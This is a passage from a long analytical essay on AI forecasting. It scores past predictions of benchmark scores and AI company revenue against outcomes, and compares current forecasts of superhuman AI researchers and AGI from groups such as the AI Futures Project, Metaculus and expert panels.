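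Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extrapolates the recent growth in research taste, another extrapolates the growth in labour that Anthropic's staff report, and a third extrapolates Anthropic's ratings of how much research Claude automates. Tom Davidson's toy model assumes a software-only singularity. These methods don't depend on the full model, but several of them rely on Anthropic's accounts of its own work. If those accounts are too optimistic, the dates based on them will all be too early.

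## How earlier forecasts turned out

Like many other forecasters, the AI Futures Project was surprised by what happened in 2026. Since 2021, forecasters have usually expected AI test scores to rise more slowly than they did, and they have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue. There are exceptions, some from very well-informed people. Hardly any forecasts of broad milestones can be checked yet, because their dates haven't arrived.

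In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on several benchmarks. The best model then solved about 7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 52% in 2025, but Google reached 50.3% in 2022. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, their central estimate for 2022 was 57%, and the result was 68%. The forecasters underestimated progress on both benchmarks. They were also overconfident, since both results fell in the far tails of their distributions. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, called the progress on MATH "much faster than predicted".

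He then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and did much better. *AI forecasting two years in* places the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result at the 66th. His median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU.

### The record so far

Several sources give numerical forecasts for 2025 and 2026. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI scored them in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and others, as well as superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers. Ajeya Cotra published forecasts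 for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, shortly before joining METR.

| Forecaster | Date made | Prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters | 2021 | 52% on MATH in 2025 | 50.3% in 2022 |
| AI Digest survey (median) | Around the end of 2024 | 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey (median) | Around the end of 2024 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) at the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
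| AI Digest survey (median) | Around the end of 2024 | 62% on Cybench (hacking contests) at the end of 2025 | 82% |
| AI Impacts survey (median) | December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054 | Riemann hypothesis, with human help, in November 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |
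| Todd | August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most LEAP forecasters | 2025 | 80% time horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| LEAP experts (median) | Late 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About a working week in September |
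| Alberto | July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 saturated around the end of 2026 | 99.9% or 62.7% in September, depending on the harness |

(The revenue figures are annualised, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by 12.)

Alberto's entry is an informal one, since he was only extending the line on a chart.

The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was off by less than a point, but many of them answered after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median among those who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the date they were forecasting.

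The respondents also expected unusually fast AI progress. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. They predicted a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd did for the end of 2026, and Todd was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel.

### Where the outcomes disagree

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which is compatible because the institute describes 33% as a minimum for the final result. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd's 53% would be eight problems, and the experts' forecast of 14% would be about two. Each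 problem is worth almost seven points, so neither score is precise, but both are far above the forecast. The experts had not expected 33% until the end of 2030.

The reported FrontierMath scores also vary by source and test version. A user's note on the forecasting site Metaculus, under *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, mentions a score of 49%, higher than the 40.7% that decided AI Digest's question. Both scores are below 85%, so the answer to the Metaculus question was no either way. The 94% comes from the corrected version of the test, but scores on the old version had already passed Todd's 32% a year early.

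AI researchers' median forecast of 2054 was much later. The Riemann proof alone leaves little doubt that AI has at least helped to solve a Millennium problem. Even allowing for Alpöge's part in the proof, a date 28 years away is too late, because AI systems had also solved many less famous open problems by October.

A median of 2054 allows some chance of an earlier date, but nobody can say how surprised the researchers should be without their full distributions. Todd's forecast is easier to score because he gave a probability for a fixed date, a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is zero. If the event counts as having happened, Todd scores (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86, while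 a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The experts were right that this was more likely than not, but it happened 14 years before that date. According to Todd, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

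### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

The *AI 2027* scenario contains enough numbers to compare with events in detail. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each measure a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had the leading companies at $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that figure by October, so an increase that was predicted to take two months took about six, which is a pace of roughly a third.

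In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the forecast pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%. The estimates differ partly because graders can combine the measures in different ways. The 65% figure averages over categories of prediction, but averaging over the individual predictions gave 75% even in February.

The published curve for METR's 80% time horizon contained an error, so the scenario's grade on this measure depends on whether it is compared with the curve or with the underlying model. The time horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve, which makes the scenario look much too fast, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, which makes it look about right.

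Another grade seems to have reversed. In February, the authors judged that AI's contribution to research was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025. After METR's investigation of Anthropic, Mowshowitz wrote in November that AI's speed-up of research was several months ahead of the scenario.

A grade of 75% is good for a story that many critics dismissed as science fiction. Its dates were also earlier than its authors' median forecasts, so they would have expected reality to fall somewhat behind. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That assumes steps nobody has yet observed will keep the same pace as the measures graded so far.

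The scenario scores much worse when measured against real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario's task lengths with those of tasks agents complete inside OpenAI, and finds that the scenario's are more than 100 times too long. Naam acknowledges that its authors had warned of a gap between benchmark times and real ones.

### Forecasts that were too bold

Both *AI 2027* and the AI Digest respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents argued that companies were training hard for this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was slightly puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. Cotra was too optimistic about every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath, but still came third out of 421.

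Company leaders have tended to predict progress too early. In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, 14 months later, AI wrote just over 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to the company. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders promise in six months arrives in six to 18 months, which fits this case fairly well. He thinks the leaders are only a little too optimistic, and closer to the truth than the superforecasters.

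Many people in the industry had also hoped that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming would make models better at messier work, as earlier training to follow instructions had done. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how that hope faded during 2025, when the new reasoning models were much better at mathematics, logic and code but not suddenly better at everything else.

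Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says they were right. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computation, counts of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Nobody else had thoroughly checked that analysis.

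Revenue is the great exception. AI Digest's median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 was $16 billion, against an outcome of $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, so revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year and not more than sixfold, as the survey's numbers suggest. Even a respondent who had known the right baseline and tripled it would have said only $19 billion. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion at the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. (Todd may have overcorrected. His median for frontier companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is $225 billion, which now looks high to him.)

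### Why the forecasts missed

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. First, he read an S-curve too much like a straight line, so he expected too little improvement from low scores. Second, in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast about halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but progress stayed on the fast trend. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

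The S-curve can't explain every miss. Steinhardt's forecasters expected scores on MATH to rise from 7% to 52% over four years, a gain of about 2.7 in log-odds. Models gained 2.6 in about one year. A forecaster who had drawn the curve perfectly but assumed the same pace would still have been three years late, because the rate at which models were improving had jumped.

Forecasters might have seen from older benchmarks how quickly scores can rise. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's first review, suggested looking at how fast scores had risen after earlier benchmarks came out. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

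Cotra's 24-hour forecast is a clear case of hedging between two trends. The longest time horizon in January was Claude Opus 4.5's, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Over the 13 months from its release to the end of 2026, the two trends lead to very different places:

| Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (the trend since 2019) | 17 hours |
| 4 months (the middle of METR's rough range for progress since 2024) | 46 hours |

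Cotra chose a value near the slow trend and raised it a little because the recent pace might be faster. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours, about what METR later found for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. She had already called the forecast much too conservative in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, written after Opus 4.6 appeared in February, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

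Giving the slower trend some weight was reasonable. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had only six data points when it first suggested that progress had sped up. The essay also gives a plausible reason to expect a return to the slower pace, the end of cheap growth in reinforcement learning. The mistake was to treat the slower trend as the safe choice, when either trend could have turned out wrong.

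In the same January list, Cotra expected the best ECI score to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. That forecast looks nearly right, since the score would reach about 168 at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. Forecasters had one obvious recent trend to extend for the ECI, but two for the time horizon.

Forecasters make the opposite error when they assume that a model that succeeds on a benchmark can do the corresponding work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models were beating humans on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. A forecaster could have predicted that score perfectly and still been badly wrong to conclude that machines would soon do the reading in offices. Epoch AI makes the same point about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning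 problems for which AI Digest's respondents forecast the scores almost exactly. The problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

Some errors in the Cybench forecasts were simpler. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and found that some had described the tasks as hard without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would bring more scrutiny.

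### From benchmark scores to broad milestones

These results are a good reason to correct forecasts of benchmark scores by working in log-odds, giving the recent pace at least as much weight as the long-run pace, and using wider intervals. Simply adding points to every forecast would be a cruder correction, and it would have increased the error on SWE-bench Verified.

The record gives much weaker support for moving every date forward, including the dates for AI that can do all of AI research or most office work.

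The longest test comes from a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, looked at the narrow tasks among them. By his count, the experts had expected nine to happen by early 2023, and ten had. Their average Brier score was 0.19. He then moved all the dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.5, so that a milestone six years away became four or nine years away. The score worsened to 0.27 with the earlier dates and 0.26 with the later ones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also calls the experts' overall verdict on progress "just right". Experts could still be underestimating the pace of AI progress now, but these results show that they don't always do so.

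Epoch AI found that AI Digest respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on their 2025 forecasts as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, if they believe the benchmarks leave out most of what it requires.

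Checking forecasts before their deadlines also biases the results toward finding them too slow. Todd reviewed forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, and several rows in the table above are about dates that haven't arrived. If a score has already passed the forecast, the forecast was too slow, but a score still below the forecast doesn't yet prove it was too fast. Suppose a forecaster predicts that ten events will happen in 2030, and five happen in 2026 and the other five in 2034. Her errors balance, yet a reviewer at the end of 2026 would find five misses, all of them too slow. The researchers' date of 2054 has the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody can show that it was too early until 2054 has passed.

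The questions also over-represent tasks with clear outcomes, which AI systems do best, because judges have to be able to agree on the result. Cotra raises this in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), where she scored ten other forecasts from her January list. She had given AI an 80% chance of doing each of five easier tasks by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones, which implied four successes on the easier tasks and one on the harder ones. By mid-August, AI had done about three of the easier tasks, including getting a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finishing a Pokémon game. It had arguably done one of the harder ones, research good enough for a top mathematics journal, though it may not have managed to write the paper.

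She estimates that AI is mastering the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she expected, but the pace varies widely by field. Progress in mathematics is far ahead of her forecasts. In logistics, she found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party by itself, and planning a wedding for 100 guests is still far off, because it takes reliability and judgment over a long project. Broad milestones probably depend more on those abilities than on the skills needed to solve Olympiad problems.

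AI can reach a milestone that requires several abilities only once it has acquired the last of them. If a forecaster expects AI to master the checkable part of research in 2028 and to acquire good judgment in 2032, she should expect full automation in 2032. If she then learns that AI will master the checkable part in 2026, she should still expect full automation in 2032, unless the news also leads her to expect good judgment sooner.

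It might do so, since AI that excels at checkable work can speed up the research that improves everything else. METR's finding at Anthropic is therefore a better reason to expect broad milestones sooner than beaten benchmarks are. Cotra doesn't think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for the extreme milestones on her January list, which included a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026.

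## What forecasters now expect

In November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. Some now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. But the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey expected AI to match leading professionals only in 2050. The two groups are answering different questions, and they also disagree about how AI will develop.

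### Tasks and tests up to 2029

It has become hard to make useful forecasts of benchmark scores for 2027 to 2029. The best systems already score close to the maximum on FrontierMath's hardest tier and, in one harness, on ARC-AGI-3, so a forecast of high scores on them in 2028 would almost certainly be right. Near-term forecasts are more useful when they are about particular feats or the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

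Anthropic said in June that, if the trend holds, AI could by 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. That looks likely on METR's tasks at a 50% success rate, since Astra's time horizon was already about a working week in September. On the messier tasks that OpenAI's staff delegate, progress would have to accelerate sharply.

*AI 2027* made a bolder forecast, with a chart that, as Naam recalls, had models completing software tasks that take people months by late 2026 and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. At METR's reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a time horizon of one working week in September 2026 would grow to about five working months by the end of 2027. Reaching a working year by then would require a doubling every 2.7 months. The chart also used the harder standard of 80% success.

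How long a task a model must manage before it can replace programmers is largely guesswork. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo had thought this would take an 80% horizon of three years, but in April he lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At that pace, lowering the threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months, since a factor of three is 1.6 doublings. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, which is nine doublings short of a working year, or 36 months at the new pace and 49 at the old one. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to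 mid-2028, and he has since replaced that forecast with a new one in November.

Other forecasters have made predictions that anyone will be able to check. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects full automation much later than Kokotajlo does, made predictions for 2027 at the end of a debate with him, summarised in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave his forecast in a February interview, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a 2025 blog post, lists what a critic of *AI 2027* expects not to happen.

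| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI completes software tasks that take a person over a year, at 80% success | By the end of 2027 | The scenario's fast course |
| *My AI Predictions for 2027* | 2025 | AI has not fully automated AI research and is "not meaningfully self-improving" | Still true at the end of 2027 | |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | February to August 2027 | |
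| Anthropic | June 2026 | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | In 2027 | The trend holds |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop | In 2027 | |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI can control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed | In 2027 | |

Erdil's predictions are unusually informative. Commercial games can last dozens of hours and depend on moving images, so they test abilities that ARC-AGI-3's small grids don't. If AI still can't finish these games at the end of 2027, even a forecaster with a median of 2040 will have been too optimistic.

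Suleyman's forecast will be hard to score because people will disagree about what counts as "most professional tasks". The word "meaningfully" creates a similar problem for the blog post's forecast. METR's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is already evidence against that forecast, unless the forecast refers only to improvement without people.

### Open forecasts of broad milestones

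The AI Futures Project now forecasts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher and of "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which would be better than the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

Other forecasters use the term "AGI" but define it differently. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's stricter definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus has one question about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass a set of language, exam and video-game tests, and another about a general system, which also has to be able to assemble a detailed model car.

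| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Median or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Apparently the same |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | No slowing down |
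| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a forecast |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 | |
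| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | AGI | About 50% by 2030 | |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | |
| Karpathy | 2025 | AGI | About a decade away | |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, Forecasting Research Institute's definition | 2047 | It arrives before 2100 |
| Experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |
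| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 | No major disruption to science |

Those in the table who made their forecasts before November did not have METR's assessment or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The four scenarios for 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are even older than those forecasts. They range from stagnation to faster progress, which covers nearly every forecast in the table.

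### The case for 2027

The AI Futures Project's argument is that AI is already speeding up AI research 1.7-fold, and that if the recent pace merely continues, AI will overtake human researchers within about a year. Lifland and colleagues reached that conclusion by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
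| Straight-line extension of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in how much each ECI point adds to AI's usefulness in research | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's ratings of how much research Claude automates | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027, if a software-only singularity occurs |
| Extension of the gains that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

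In the second row, the date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the settings. In the third, the date is July if AI contributed almost nothing a year earlier, and December if the staff's reports are accurate. Most of the simpler methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates are too late if that acceleration continues.

The six methods share most of their evidence, so the fact that nearly all of them give a date in 2027 is weaker confirmation than six independent results would be. Nearly all of that evidence comes from inside Anthropic, and the group says METR's report influenced it more than any other source. If METR has overestimated how much AI contributed to the acceleration, several of these dates will be wrong for the same reason.

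The group's earlier forecasts show how much depends on this speed-up. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it predicted a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Kokotajlo's own date was around 2030 and that the model gave 2034 for superintelligence. In August, the AI Futures Project said its dates had moved only slightly earlier. Then METR reported a much larger speed-up than the model had predicted, and Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

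These are reasonable responses to new evidence, and a group that refused to change its dates would deserve less trust. But if one number can shift a forecast by three years in a week, the forecast could shift back just as quickly.

Cotra's naive extrapolation, which she does not offer as her median forecast, reaches superintelligence within a year. It depends on the acceleration compounding, so that a lab that now does a year's work in a month would soon do it in even less time.

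Paul Christiano estimates a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows AI development down. He gave the estimate on a podcast, and Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes the condition. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself here, and he led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until this year.

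That is a high probability for such an extraordinary event, but Christiano still thinks it more likely not to happen by then. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in AI safety expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. The magazine also points out that this community is small. For example, Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, so their conclusions aren't independent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks the updates are in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2028.

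The companies' own statements are consistent with these forecasts. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Random Archivist's *2027* reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors he expected AI to speed up Google's work further over the next twelve months. These executives know more about their companies' progress than outsiders do, but they also benefit from optimism.

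### Why others expect it later

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the best direct reply to the AI Futures Project. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but he became less comfortable with them after more thought. He objects that METR studied only whether AI can automate AI research, so its findings don't address whether a superhuman AI researcher could quickly master every other profession.

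Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 40% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028 and, if that happens, a 30% chance of mastering all other expert work soon afterwards. Her probability for both is 12%. If she raises the first figure to 80% after reading METR's report, her probability for both rises to 24%, so she still considers superintelligence by about 2029 unlikely. Kokotajlo might put both figures near 80%, which gives about 64%.

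Tadepalli also suspects that a growing supply of chips for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, which is a separate use of chips. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, likewise attribute much of the acceleration to a faster inflow of money and other resources, though they don't determine how much AI contributed. If they are right, the acceleration depends partly on spending that can't keep growing faster each year.

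Alexander's reasons for a median of 2034 are less specific. He thinks AI is in some sense already smart enough for most knowledge work, but is held back because it gets confused, makes things up and lacks initiative. He expects those faults to shrink at about the pace of METR's trend. He can't estimate what will happen when there is far more research talent than computation. He writes that progress could go "vertical" or stall for lack of chips.

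If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his three dates imply that the chance of AGI is about 17% per year until then, but only about 6% per year between 2028 and 2034. That drop would make sense if he expects the current burst of progress either to lead to AGI soon or to fade, and he does give a worldwide shortage of computation around 2028 as a reason for later dates.

Metaculus forecasters have moved a long way too. In 2020 their median for AGI was roughly 50 years off, according to TechBullion. Superforecasters may have moved almost as far, since a reader's comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* mentions an earlier survey of them with a median of 2081. (The surveys didn't define AGI identically, so part of the fall to 2047 may come from the wording.)

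### What the sceptics predict

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September. One of his long-standing arguments is that they generate text token by token, so small errors build up until a long answer goes wrong. If that is right, models should fail at very long pieces of work.

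Results in mathematics in 2026 have weakened LeCun's argument that errors compound as a model's output gets longer. Claude's original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines. If Claude had made an uncorrected error on one line in a million, on average, its chance of finishing without a mistake would have been about 1 in 24 million. It succeeded because it fixed the errors that Lean detected. LeCun's argument could still hold where nothing reveals an error, and agents at OpenAI do leave mistakes in work that looks finished.

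LeCun also argues that text alone can't teach a system how the physical world behaves. Erdil's laundry-folding robots would be a fair test of that, although LeCun could answer that a robot trained on video and touch is no longer a language model. His claim is hard to refute until people agree on how much a developer can add to a language model before it becomes something else.

Gary Marcus predicts that these systems will remain unreliable, which is easier to check. The Independent reports that he called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Evidence from 2026 on delegated work largely supports his prediction. Agents at OpenAI still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff give them, though their success rate doubled between March and October. But Marcus also dismissed as fantasy the progress in mathematics that has since happened. That progress shows that a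 generally unreliable system can still do extraordinary things when something checks its work.

When o3 appeared in December 2024, François Chollet said AGI will have arrived when nobody can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation could still invent such tasks, the games in ARC-AGI-3, but six months later Astra was playing them more efficiently than the typical human tester. ARC Prize says its series of benchmarks measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Version 3 covered four parts of that gap: exploring, modelling a new environment, setting goals, and planning.

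Chollet's view therefore implies that models will again score low on a new test, probably one of invention over a long period. They quite likely will, but a low score is weaker evidence for late AGI than it used to be, because models closed the last such gap in half a year. A low score in 2027 would be more persuasive if models still scored low on the test in 2028.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that AGI is about a decade away because current agents are not close to general ability. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they can't keep learning from experience as an employee does and are poor at using a computer. Both complaints have held up reasonably well. METR found that time horizons were much shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Better notes and summaries only partly make up for the fact that a model's weights don't change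 as it works. Karpathy will have been too pessimistic if agents deployed at a company in 2027 can be clearly better at their work after three months.

Karpathy's estimate of a decade from 2025 points to 2035, only a year after Alexander's median and about three years after that of Metaculus. He counted as a sceptic because so many people around him expected AGI within two or three years, but he is an optimist by the standards of the expert panel.

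### How much of the gap is definition?

Wording alone moved the median forecast in AI Impacts' survey by 69 years. The researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines able to automate every occupation. (TechBullion misreports the first date as 2040.) Occupations consist of tasks, so the second event should follow almost immediately from the first. People probably picture different things when they read "tasks" and "occupations".

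Lifland's date of 2027 is for AI that can take over AI research, while the expert panel's date of 2050, 23 years later, is for AI that outperforms leading professionals in every non-physical occupation. The closest match to the panel's event in the forecasts of Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, is TED-AI. The group's members give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The midpoint of that range is 50%, so a typical median for TED-AI is about the end of 2027. By the group's own forecasts, then, the difference in definitions explains perhaps one year of the gap, or two for its more cautious members.

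About three more years of the gap could come from news that the panel had not seen, because it answered in the spring, when Lifland's median was still around 2030. The remaining gap is roughly 19 years.

The gap between the two forecasts is larger once their conditions are removed. The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. A forecaster who holds both views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so her unconditional median is later than 2050. Lifland's date assumes no deliberate slowdown. Allowing for one would push his date back and narrow the gap, but only slightly if he thinks a long pause is unlikely.

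A panel member could attribute much more of the gap to definitions than Lifland would. She might expect AI to take over AI research in 2035, but medicine, law and sales only in 2050, because data in those fields accumulate slowly. If she answered Lifland's question, the gap between their forecasts would shrink from 23 years to eight, so she would attribute 15 years to the difference in definitions. Lifland would attribute only one or two years to it, because he expects a superhuman AI researcher to master those other fields almost at once. They would need to settle how well skill transfers between fields before they could agree on how much of the gap comes from definitions.

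Forecasts of what AI could do are also easy to confuse with forecasts of how much it will be used. Alexander estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Adding ten years to his median of 2034 for the capability gives about 2044, though medians add only approximately. A newspaper could accurately report either year as his date for "AI doing office work".

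Medians can also exaggerate a disagreement between people forecasting the same event. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. When both were asked how likely AI was to become more competent than any human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo said over 50% and Erdil said about 20%. Patel reports that both considered this a fairly small difference. A difference of that size can still put two medians more than a decade apart if the lower probability rises slowly. A forecaster who starts from 20% at the end of 2028 and adds 2.5 percentage points each year reaches 50% at the end of 2040.

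### Disagreements about the world

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Christiano think the research loop probably does or could compound, while Tadepalli suspects that extra chips explain much of what METR saw. If AI's contribution keeps growing as fast as the AI Futures Project thinks it did between May and November, the speed-up will rise from 1.7 to roughly 3.5 by May 2027. A reading still near 1.7 by then would suggest that the loop isn't compounding, and the AI Futures Project's dates should then move later.

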